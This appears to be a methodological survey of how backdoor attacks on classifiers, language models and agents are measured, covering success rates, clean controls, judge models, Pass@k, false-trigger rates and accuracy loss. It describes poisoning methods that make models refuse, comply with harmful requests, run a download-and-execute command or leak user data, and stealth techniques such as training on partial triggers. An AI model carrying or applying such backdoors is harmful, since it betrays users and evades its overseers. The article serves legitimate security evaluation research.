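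An attacker should care about changed labels too, because getting a post past the filter achieves nothing if the rewriting has removed the hatred from it.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues suggest judging an attack by what its inventors claim it does. If they call it a backdoor, the ASRD is the appropriate measure. If they present it as a way to fool ordinary models, they should compare it with other attacks of that kind, which need no poisoning. This is a sensible rule for comparing attacks, because otherwise an attack that combines both methods would seem to be a stronger backdoor merely because its trigger is more disruptive.

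### Use of the control in recent work

Papers still commonly report ASR without subtracting the clean model's rate. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes ASR and clean accuracy as the two usual metrics, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses the same pair. Skipping the subtraction matters more for backdoors with a deliberately low ASR, since a clean-model rate of 20% would be a small part of a 95% ASR but most of a 30% one.

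The control often takes little extra work, because researchers already have a clean model for comparing accuracy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports accuracy for both clean and backdoored models, but gives the ASR only for the backdoored ones. On a set of traffic signs, the ASR was 75.0% for one network and 70.8% for another. Testing the clean models on the same triggered images would have shown how much of the ASR was due to the backdoor.

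In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) tested clean and backdoored image classifiers on the same triggered images. Their attack edits a classifier's weights and then computes a trigger that pushes images of one class towards another. Such a trigger can also work on an unedited network, so the clean models served as a control. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the average ASR was about 53% for the clean models and 93% for the backdoored ones.

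The results behind these averages varied widely. For one pair of blood-cell types, the ASR rose from 0% to 89%, so the weight edit caused all of it. For cars that the attacker wanted classified as trucks, it rose only from 91% to 95%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A reader who saw only the backdoored models' rates, 89% and 95%, would think the second backdoor was slightly stronger.

Eggen and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mattered for the clean models too. For one pair of classes in a set of tissue images, the clean rate was 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 points either way, so a single clean model could have given a badly misleading baseline.

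## Deciding what counts as success in generated text and agent actions

An image classifier either gives the target label or it doesn't, so counting successes is mechanical. A language model has no fixed set of answers. It can word the same refusal in countless ways, and a small change to a command can leave its effect intact or make it useless. The ASR is still a proportion, but the evaluator now has to choose the test behind it:

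ASR = triggered prompts whose output passes the success test ÷ all triggered prompts

Exact matching looks for one fixed string. Pattern matching accepts any text of a certain form, or any phrase on a list. A judge model is a second language model that reads the output and classifies it by written instructions. For an agent, meaning a model that can run commands or use other tools, the evaluator can also let the action run on an isolated computer and see what happens. Each test can err in both directions:

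| Test | Successes it can miss | Failures it can count as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same behaviour in other words | A warning that quotes the payload |
| Pattern match | Variants that nobody foresaw | Harmless text that fits the pattern |
| Judge model | Behaviour outside a narrow definition | Behaviour that the judge misreads |
| Execution | Attempts that fail only because of the test environment, such as a blocked network | Effects with another cause, such as an unrelated download |

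The right test for an attack's success depends on its payload. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) uses three tests for models that work with code. When the attack is meant to make the model call insecure code secure, the test looks for the label "safe". When it is meant to insert a link into a comment, the test looks for the attacker's exact web address, because the link won't work otherwise. When it is meant to produce vulnerable code, which can take many forms, the test uses regular expressions to match a range of strings.

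### Reworded refusals that looked like cures

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. It made the models answer requests that began with "Current year: 2024" with a fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." They then tried two ways to remove the backdoor. The first switched off the attention heads (components that carry information between words) most responsible for it. The second computed a "backdoor vector" from the average activity of those heads and subtracted it from the model's internal activations at one layer.

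An attack counted as successful only if the output contained the fixed sentence. That sentence has "cannot" in the paper's definition of the test but "can not" in its example of a poisoned output, and a literal search for one spelling would miss the other. The ASR before removal was 100%, so the code evidently searched for the spelling that appeared in the outputs.

In 2026 another researcher repeated both experiments on 256 triggered requests that the models had not seen in training. Switching off 32 heads in Llama cut the exact-match ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%, so the backdoor seemed to have failed on 89 of the 256 requests. However, 58 outputs contained a variation of "We are sorry". When a judge model counted refusals in any wording, the ASR was about 99%.

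Subtracting the vector looked far more effective, removing about 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama and 75% in Qwen as measured by exact matching. But at the layer where it seemed to work best in Llama, 69.5% of the outputs were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

To measure whether the models had really recovered, the researcher had the judge sort every output into one of four categories:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
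- Strange: an appropriate answer with something irrelevant added, or with small typos.
- Wrong: an answer that contains an error, misses the question or breaks one of its instructions.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or a made-up excuse.

The share of good answers then gives a behavioural ASR:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ expected share of good answers)

The expected share of good answers comes from a baseline without the trigger, because these models don't always answer well even then. For Llama, the expected share was 65.63%. After removal, 30.47% of its answers to triggered requests were good, so the behavioural ASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 54%. The ASR had been 100% before removal, so by this measure 46% of the backdoor behaviour was removed, rather than the apparent 95%. For Qwen, 20.70% of the answers were good against an expected 73.83%, which puts removal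 at 28% rather than the apparent 75%.

The success test also affected which intervention looked best. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama looked best under exact matching, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. The 46% figure is for the layer with the most good answers. At layer 20, at most about 3% of the answers were good, which would put behavioural removal there at roughly 5%, compared with 95% under exact matching.

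The behavioural measure is also biased, because it counts every answer that isn't good as a success for the attacker. Subtracting a vector can damage a model, and the resulting wrong answers raise the behavioural ASR just as refusals do. The 46% therefore shows how far Llama recovered, but the judged refusal rate is a better measure of how much of the backdoor survived.

Exact matching can also miss a backdoor completely. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teachers had a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal sentence. Some students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, on prompts without the backdoor's training examples. By exact matching, every student had an ASR of 0.0%, because none reproduced the fixed sentence. But a judge model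 found that one of them refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 1.5% for the same model before distillation.

Some of these refusals would be hard to recognise as an attack. One student, asked for a database query with the trigger "BadMagic" in the request, declined because "BadMagic" was not valid in the query language. An engineer could easily mistake this for sensible input checking.

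A looser match doesn't solve the problem. Mansurov and colleagues considered searching for general phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this missed refusals worded differently and flagged answers that only happened to contain the phrase. They took their strict test from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoors in language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also follows BackdoorLLM but applies a nearly opposite test, counting a response as a refusal if it contains any of eight phrases, including "sorry" and "I do not". By this rule, a helpful reply that begins "Sorry to hear that" counts as a successful attack.

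### Checking the judge

A judge model needs its own evaluation. The researcher who repeated the removal experiments labelled 280 outputs by hand and agreed with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 256 of them, or 91.4%. After reading Gemini's reasoning on the other 24, the researcher concluded that Gemini had been wrong on 13 and the hand label on 11. That makes Gemini 95.4% accurate and the researcher 96.1%. Both figures are probably slightly too high, since some of the 256 matching labels may also be wrong. Errors of this size can't explain a gap between 65% and 99%, but they would matter when comparing two defences that leave ASRs of 3% and 6%.

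Mansurov and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against exact matching on the teacher models, which repeated the fixed refusal sentence almost word for word. The two methods gave refusal rates that differed by no more than one percentage point. Exact matching was a sensible choice here, but the check covered only the refusals that are easiest to recognise. They also compared 50 of the judge's labels with human labels and found 98% agreement, though one disagreement in 50 is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

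The judge's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. Mansurov and colleagues instructed their judge to count only explicit refusals, so evasive or nonsensical replies counted as non-refusals. The four-category judge also counted made-up excuses as refusals. Both rules are defensible, but they produce ASRs that are not directly comparable, so evaluators should publish the instructions with the scores.

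### When the target is compliance with harmful requests

Some backdoors do the reverse and make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, define success for these attacks as a non-refusal of a harmful request. Refusals without the trigger count towards clean accuracy. A common way to detect non-refusals is to search for a list of phrases:

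ASR = triggered harmful requests whose answer contains no listed refusal phrase ÷ all triggered harmful requests

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula, and *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) applies the same rule with a list that includes "I apologize", "As an AI", "I cannot" and "I do not".

Here an unusually worded refusal counts as compliance and raises the ASR, making the attack look stronger than it is, whereas it made the attack look weaker when the target was a fixed refusal. Gibberish, empty replies and harmless answers also count as compliance. Yu and colleagues, who used a phrase list for a second backdoor of this kind, give an example in which the request is for a virtual model of an illegal construction project. The backdoored model describes a two-storey hotel with a roof garden and a pool. This answer would count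 as compliance because it contains no refusal, but it wouldn't help anyone to break the law.

The phrase list can also miss real successes. Detailed instructions for a crime would count as a failed attack if they began with an apology or contained "I do not" anywhere.

These errors make it hard to compare models. In the experiments of Makhlouf and colleagues, GPT-2 had the highest ASR, at 95.2%, compared with 89.5% for Llama-2-7B. GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model, and a non-refusal test can't show whether its answers would have helped an attacker.

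A judge can apply a stricter standard than a phrase list. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), the judge rejects answers that refuse, change the subject or promise help without providing anything of substance, but accepts detailed harmful content even after a short disclaimer. The choice of test can greatly change the measured success rate. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025), which studies attacks without a backdoor, reports a success rate of 96.4% against GPT-4 with a phrase list and 69.2% with a judge. Even the judge's figure doesn't show that the harmful instructions were correct.

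### A command as the payload

With an agent, the payload can be an action. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an attacker who can only publish text on the web could make an agent run a malicious command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's address and immediately runs it, so the attacker can change the script without modifying the model again.

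They built the agents from the beginning:

1. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B) on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison.
2. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of general conversation and command-line work.
3. They trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the safer one.
4. They used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

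The attacker has no influence after the first step. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a log or a chat message. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

They also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were fake conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers or change notes, which stated that the trigger calls for the command. With the file-path trigger, declarations made the final 4B agent produce the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and demonstrations did so on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations teach the model a supposed fact, which later training doesn't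 correct, while demonstrations teach it a habit of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite. The remaining figures are for declarations.

The clean training steps barely weakened the file-path backdoor. On the same measure, the 4B agent scored 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning it averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, so testing at that stage would have badly underestimated the threat. The test used none of the file paths in the poisoned data, which shows that the backdoor also worked on new paths.

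Hu and colleagues counted an output as a success if it matched a regular expression that required the download command `curl`, the attacker's address and an instruction to pass the result straight to the command-line program `bash`, with any options in between. They then had a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine samples of the matching outputs. It rated 98.5% of the file-path payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string payloads as commands that would work if pasted into a terminal.

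This check shows that the pattern rarely counted broken commands, but not how many working commands it missed, because the judge was given only outputs that matched. For example, an agent that saved the script to a file and ran it in a second step would probably have scored as a failure. The ASR also counts commands that the agents wrote, even though a sandbox or a request for human approval might stop them from running in a real deployment.

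As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to models trained without poison, one of each size. These models never produced the command, so the ASR needed no correction for a baseline rate. This is much less surprising than a zero rate of refusals would be, because a clean model has no reason to write an invented web address. The poisoned agents performed about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks, and the backdoor still had some effect at far lower poisoning rates.

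### One try or thirty-two

Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce the payload once and a normal answer the next time. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 outputs for each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger. Pass@1 is the share of all outputs that contained the payload, and Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 did. These are the averages for the final agents, with the lowest and highest of three training runs in brackets:

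| Trigger | Model size | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 4B | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| File path | 1.7B | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| File path | 0.6B | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
| Rare string | 4B | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |

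Hu and colleagues report in their abstract that the 4B model's ASR is roughly 92%, but they don't mention that this figure allows 32 tries. A reader used to image classifiers would probably assume one try, which gives an ASR of 51%.

Results also varied widely between training runs. For the rare string at 4B, Pass@32 ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, far more than the sampling error of about 1 point with 1,000 prompts. Average ASR rises with model size for both triggers, but the ranges for the rare string overlap, so three runs per size are only weak evidence of a trend for that trigger. The evidence is stronger for the file path, where the worst 4B run scored higher than the best 1.7B run.

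If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the two measures would be linked by a simple formula:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the rare string at 4B, p is 1.8%, so if tries were independent, at least one of 32 would succeed about 44% of the time (1 − 0.982^32). The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in certain runs and prompts.

Differences between runs explain only a small part of the gap. Pass@1 averaged 1.8% across the three runs, with a low of 0.2% and a high of 4.0%, so the third run must have been about 1.2%. Applying the formula to each run separately and averaging the results gives about 37%, still far above the observed 10.5%. Most of the clustering was by prompt. In the strongest run, Pass@1 was 3.96% and Pass@32 was 20.0%, but Pass@32 would have been about 73% if every prompt had been equally likely to produce the payload. Four prompts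 in five never produced it, and the rest produced it in about six of their 32 tries on average.

Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm, since the agent gives a normal answer. However, Pass@32 measures repeated tries at the same prompt, while different users send different prompts. For 32 prompts picked at random, the chance of at least one success can be calculated from the average Pass@1, and in the strongest run it would be about 73%. The Pass@32 of 20% therefore greatly understates the threat that Hu and colleagues describe, although it overstates the threat from a single encounter with the trigger fivefold.

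Evaluators should therefore report both measures. Pass@1 gives the risk per encounter and lets readers estimate the risk over many different prompts. Pass@k shows how much an attacker gains by repeating the same prompt, and comparing the two shows whether successes cluster on particular prompts. Pass@k never falls as k grows, so readers can't compare a Pass@32 from one study with a Pass@10 from another.

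The sampling method also affects the measured ASR. Mansurov and colleagues and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* both used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt gives the same output. A prompt that produces the payload in one random sample out of five would usually not produce it under greedy decoding, so an ASR of 0% under greedy decoding doesn't rule out a substantial Pass@32.

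## Measuring how often a backdoor fires without its trigger

A backdoor that fires without its trigger can make the whole attack fail. Ordinary users see wrong answers and complain, and an engineer who investigates the complaints may find the backdoor.

False activations also show how precisely the model has learned the trigger. If it responds to similar features too, it has learned a looser rule than the attacker intended. This makes the backdoor easier to discover, because a defender doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly.

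The basic measure is the false-trigger rate:

false-trigger rate = inputs without the full trigger that produce the target behaviour ÷ all tested inputs without the full trigger

As with the ASR, a test of a classifier should leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. The result depends heavily on which inputs the evaluator picks. Suppose the trigger is the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", added to a film review. The evaluator could use three test sets:

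| Test set | Example | What a high rate would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Unmodified film reviews | Users will set off the backdoor in normal use |
| Partial triggers | Reviews with "I have watched this movie last weekend" added | One piece of the trigger is enough |
| Near-misses | Reviews with "pals" in place of "friends", or with an unrelated sentence in the trigger's place | The model responds to a broader category than the attacker chose |

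A backdoor can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a false-trigger rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator describes the test set.

### Fragments of a trigger sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, used this trigger sentence from an earlier attack to plant a backdoor in a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, then added shorter versions of it to clean reviews. The full sentence produced the target label 95.97% of the time, "I have watched this movie with my friends" 94.41%, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" 92.65%. Real reviewers could easily write either of the shorter sentences. A clean BERT gave the target label to only about 7% of the same reviews, so the poisoning caused nearly all of these errors.

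One suggested explanation is based on attention, the weight the model gives each word when computing its output. In the backdoored model, almost all the weight fell on the words of the trigger sentence, and a fragment of that sentence still received a large share.

Their metric, the false triggered rate (FTR), has two parts. For a single fragment S, it is the ASR that S achieves when the evaluator adds it to every clean input outside the target class. For the whole trigger T, it is the average over fragments that people might plausibly write:

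FTR(S) = share of non-target inputs x for which f(x + S) = t

FTR(T) = average of FTR(S) over the chosen fragments S of T

Ideally, the evaluator would use only reviews that already contain the fragment. Yang and colleagues decided against this because a test set may include very few such reviews, and because each fragment would be tested on a different set of reviews.

They used five fragments for each trigger. On IMDB the average was 75.6% with three fragments, 63.9% with five, 66.0% with seven and 64.4% with nine, so they considered five enough. But a stable average can hide large differences between fragments. In a similar attack on Amazon product reviews, the two fragments that contained "last weekend" set off the backdoor more than 99% of the time, while the other three set it off 7% to 45% of the time. The model had apparently learned "last weekend" as the trigger, and the average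 of 55% describes none of the five fragments well. The average also gives every fragment equal weight, although a common phrase will expose the backdoor much sooner than a rare one.

### Training on partial triggers

Yang and colleagues' remedy, which they call SOS, is to show the model incomplete triggers during training and teach it to ignore them. The attacker picks a few words from the trigger sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and proceeds as follows:

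1. Train a clean classifier.
2. Add all three words to 10% of the examples outside the target class, and change their labels to the target.
3. Add each pair of the words to other examples, both inside and outside the target class, and leave the labels alone.
4. Continue training on these examples, but change only the embeddings of the three words, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

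The third step has to include examples from the target class. Otherwise the pairs would appear only with other labels, and the model could learn them as the trigger of a second backdoor.

These are the results for the original sentence attack and for SOS. The Twitter and Jigsaw datasets are for detecting abusive posts:

| Dataset | Sentence attack: ASR | Sentence attack: FTR | SOS: ASR | SOS: FTR |
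|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% |
| Amazon | 99.50% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% |
| Yelp | 98.54% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 99.98% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw | 99.49% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% |

Most of the remaining false triggers are probably ordinary classification errors. Yang and colleagues also tested three of the IMDB fragments on a clean model, which had an average rate of 6.5%, compared with 8.1% for SOS on the same fragments.

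The remedy made the backdoor less durable in one case. When the backdoor had been planted using Yelp reviews, fine-tuning the model on clean IMDB reviews cut the ASR of SOS to 40%, while the sentence attack's ASR stayed at 96%. In the other two combinations of datasets tested with SOS, its ASR stayed above 94%.

The SOS backdoor also fires on any sentence that contains all three words. The sentence "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend" had an ASR of 95.80%. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage because the attacker can vary the wording. But ordinary film reviewers will sometimes use all three words too, and the FTR excludes these cases because the full trigger is present.

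### Single words and accidental triggers

In their benchmark of text attacks, Cui and colleagues measured stealth by how much a trigger disturbs a text's fluency and grammar. They did not adopt the FTR, which they considered meaningful only for triggers made of several words, such as sentences or word combinations. A one-word trigger can't be split into separate words, and Yang and colleagues themselves gave no FTR for the rare-word attack they tested. The FTR therefore can't be used to rank all text attacks.

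A one-word trigger can still activate a backdoor by accident. Language models split unusual words into shorter pieces, and Yang and colleagues noticed that some swear words in the abuse datasets contained pieces identical to their rare trigger words. Common trigger words are a more obvious risk, and *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes backdoors that respond to them. Among the clean coding instructions used for training, 23% contain the trigger "given" and 15% contain "function", but only 0.1% contain "please".

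Activations by users who happen to type the full trigger are not false triggers, since the backdoor is doing what the attacker trained it to do. They expose it just the same, so an evaluator should estimate both. If q is the share of ordinary inputs that contain the full trigger by chance, then:

accidental activation rate = q × ASR + (1 − q) × false-trigger rate

Suppose the ASR is 95% and the false-trigger rate is 0.3%. If q, the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger, is 0.1%, the backdoor fires on about 0.4% of ordinary inputs, mostly ones without the trigger. If q is 23%, it fires on about 22%, nearly always because the user typed the trigger, so making the model's rule for recognizing the trigger more precise would hardly help the attacker.

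### Near-misses

A near-miss test replaces the trigger with something similar. In 2017, for example, Chen and colleagues tested their face-recognition backdoor with the wrong pair of glasses. For text, *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) puts the trigger word in a background description, where changing it doesn't alter the task, and uses a language model to propose 8 to 15 synonyms with the same grammatical form. The triggered and clean prompts then differ only in that word, so a consistent difference in the model's behaviour must come from it.

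Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, report a measure called near-trigger accuracy. They replace the trigger with a similar-looking but distinct one and count how often the model behaves normally:

near-trigger accuracy = near-miss inputs without the target behaviour ÷ all near-miss inputs

The false-trigger rate on near-misses is 100% minus the near-trigger accuracy. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that it would comply with harmful requests after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. One of the models complied with 96% of triggered requests and refused all requests that had no trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so it complied with 7% of requests that contained a similar phrase. A test on trigger-free requests alone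 would have missed these false triggers.

Near-trigger accuracy can also change during training. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter language model, on poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The model still stayed in English without the trigger, but its near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat. Further training on clean text quickly brought it back to nearly 100%, while the ASR declined only slowly. For a time, clean training made the backdoor more precise without removing it, which Souly and colleagues point out gives an attacker a reason to poison data early in training.

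Synonyms alone can give a misleadingly good result. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tests a robot-control model that fails at sorting cubes when the instruction contains "[DISRUPT]" and the robot's state contains a second trigger. With the second trigger present throughout, the results were:

| Text in the instruction | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| "[DISRUPT]", the trained trigger | 67% |
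| The same word in lower case | 69% |
| "disrupt" without brackets, "attack now" and similar phrases | 0% |
| "[KEY]", never used in training | 48% |
| "[STOP]", never used in training | 32% |

The model had partly learned to respond to any word in square brackets, which became clear only when other words replaced the trigger. An evaluator who tried only paraphrases would conclude that the model had learned the exact trigger.

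Some attackers want inputs that are close to the trigger to fire the backdoor too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, built a backdoor that makes a model write long summaries when the user asks it to summarise "briefly". The attacker wants to run up costs, since providers often charge several times more for output than for input. The attack relies on honest users to set off the backdoor, so it takes effect more often if synonyms of "briefly" also work.

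This payload doesn't clearly succeed or fail, so Li and colleagues measured the average length of the summaries relative to those the same model writes when asked to summarise "tersely". Synonyms of "briefly" made the poisoned model's summaries almost as long as those it wrote when asked to be verbose. They also lengthened a clean model's summaries considerably, so the backdoor accounts only for the increase beyond the clean model's.

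### Ordinary inputs and very small rates

On ordinary inputs, false-trigger rates are usually much lower. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted backdoors that make an agent send a user's stored information to the attacker. The triggers were sets of one to five technical terms, all of which had to appear in the query. They then gave three backdoored models 5,000 general queries each and counted false activations:

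| Words in the trigger | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four or five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

As with the download command of Hu and colleagues, a clean model would not do this by chance, so these rates need no correction for ordinary errors. Using two trigger words instead of one clearly reduced activations, from about 60 to 15 for Qwen. The later differences were about five queries each and could be chance. Longer triggers didn't weaken the attack. The ASR was 94% to 97% with one word and 98% to 99% with five.

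Tests with general queries probably underestimate how often these backdoors would fire without their triggers in use. The triggers include names of streaming software and terms from machine-learning courses, and the attacker would offer each model to people who use such words every day. A partial-trigger test, with queries that contain only one of two required terms, would be closer to what these people type.

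Even a small rate matters in a widely used system. At 0.3%, a million queries without the trigger would produce 3,000 false activations:

0.003 × 1,000,000 = 3,000

At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one activation in 1,000 queries would be 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. The estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on only 15 activations in 5,000 queries. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 0.5%, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000 activations per million queries.

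If the test produces no false activations at all, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a backdoor never fires in n queries without its trigger, its false activation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the same rule that applies to a perfect ASR. Zero activations in 50 queries therefore show only that the rate is below about 6%, and zero in 5,000 show only that it is below about 0.06%, or 600 activations per million queries. To show that a backdoor misfires less than once in a million queries, an evaluator would need about three million queries without an activation. The bound holds only for queries like those in the test, so 5,000 general questions would be weak evidence about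 a model that people use mainly for code.

### When the trigger makes almost no difference

A false-trigger rate can be so high that the trigger makes little difference. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that list the objects in a photograph and the relations between them, such as a person standing near a car. The trigger, a small green patch near the corner of the image, is meant to make the model describe whatever is related to a car as "in front of" it.

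To measure false activations, they took clean images and looked at pairs of objects in which the second was a car and the true relation was something else. The false activation recall is the share of these pairs for which "in front of" appears among the model's highest-ranked predictions for the image. Subtracting it from the ASR gives a net success:

net success = ASR − false activation recall

A RelationFormer model simply trained on poisoned images had an attack success rate of 21.4%, counting the top 100 predictions per image. Its false activation recall was 21.2%, so the net success was only 0.2 points. The model had learned to overuse "in front of" for cars whether or not the patch was there.

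The clean RelationFormer gave the attacker's relation for 0.7% of the triggered pairs, 20.7 points below the poisoned model's ASR. The poison caused this difference, but the trigger contributed almost nothing to it, which a comparison with the clean model alone would not have revealed. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the ASR with both a clean model's rate and the same poisoned model's rate on trigger-free inputs.

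Chang and colleagues' full attack adds a training penalty for predicting "in front of" when the patch is absent, much as SOS trains on partial triggers. It also adds a term that pushes the attacker's relation up the ranking. With both terms, the ASR rose to 48.5% and the false activation recall fell to 4.7%, a net success of 43.8 points.

Papers should report net success alongside the two rates used to calculate it. On another model, a version of the attack without the penalty had a net success of 39.1 points, the difference between an ASR of 53.6% and a false activation recall of 14.5%. An attack with an ASR of 39.1% and no false activations would get the same score, but users would be much less likely to discover it.

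## Measuring damage to the model's ordinary performance and behaviour

A backdoor that never fires by accident can still harm the model. Poisoned training changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary inputs, so the model may make more mistakes or start refusing harmless requests. Users can notice this even if nobody enters the trigger.

The usual measure is the clean accuracy drop, which *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) defines as:

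clean accuracy drop = clean reference model's accuracy − backdoored model's accuracy

For image classifiers the drop is usually small. In a 2023 study of how trigger design affects attacks, Abad and colleagues found that accuracy fell in almost all cases, but by less than 1%. The results of Tajalli and colleagues differ more between attacks. These are their clean accuracies for a standard network, ResNet18, with 5% of the data poisoned (except for DFBA, which needs no poison):

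| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 94.7% | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| BadNets | 94.5% | 72.9% | 58.4% |
| Blend | 94.3% | 72.4% | 58.2% |
| BppAttack | 94.4% | 73.0% | 59.4% |
| Adap-Patch | 93.9% | 70.9% | 57.0% |
| WaNet | 93.4% | 66.8% | 57.9% |
| DFBA | 94.3% | 72.0% | 56.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the difference between two independent accuracies near 73% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. So the 0.4-point drop for BadNets could be chance, but the 6.5-point drop for WaNet could not. WaNet's accuracy was just as low, at 66.6%, when only 0.3% of the data was poisoned, so the amount of poison is probably not the cause. The cause seems more likely to be something else in WaNet's training procedure, which the attacker controls. Running that procedure without poisoned images would test this.

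The drop also depends on the network. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, it was 1.3 points for ResNet18 but 4.6 points for VGG16, an older design. On Imagenette, WaNet caused a drop of 8.6 points at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but only 1.1 points at 5%. This reversal is odd, and it is hard to interpret with one training run per setting.

Outside image classification, the damage can be worse. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares attacks on models that classify items by their links to other items. Nearly all the attacks lowered clean accuracy, and two, EBA-C and ECGBA, lowered it severely.

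Some backdoored models score higher than the clean one. *Can You Hear It?* (2021), which tests ultrasonic triggers on speech recognisers, reports that backdoored convolutional networks were slightly more accurate on a ten-word task, and suggests that poisoned data might help a model generalise. But the same networks lost accuracy on the full set of words, and LSTMs, another type of network, showed the opposite pattern, so chance seems at least as good an explanation.

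### What the average hides

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes. Poisoning lowers its accuracy on one class from 95% to 85% and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average falls by only one point:

change in average accuracy = sum of the changes in each class ÷ number of classes = −10 ÷ 10 = −1

With 100 classes, a ten-point loss in one class would lower the average by only 0.1 points, which would be easy to miss. If another class gained ten points, the average wouldn't change.

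Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found both effects in models that defenders had repaired. They planted three kinds of backdoor in classifiers for three datasets and applied up to six repair methods, each three times. From each attempt they kept the version with the best average accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. Only then did they compare each class's accuracy before and after the repair. These are four of their results, in percentage points except for the ASR:

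| Dataset | Attack and repair method | ASR after repair | Change in average accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets, ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets, ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 25.00 |
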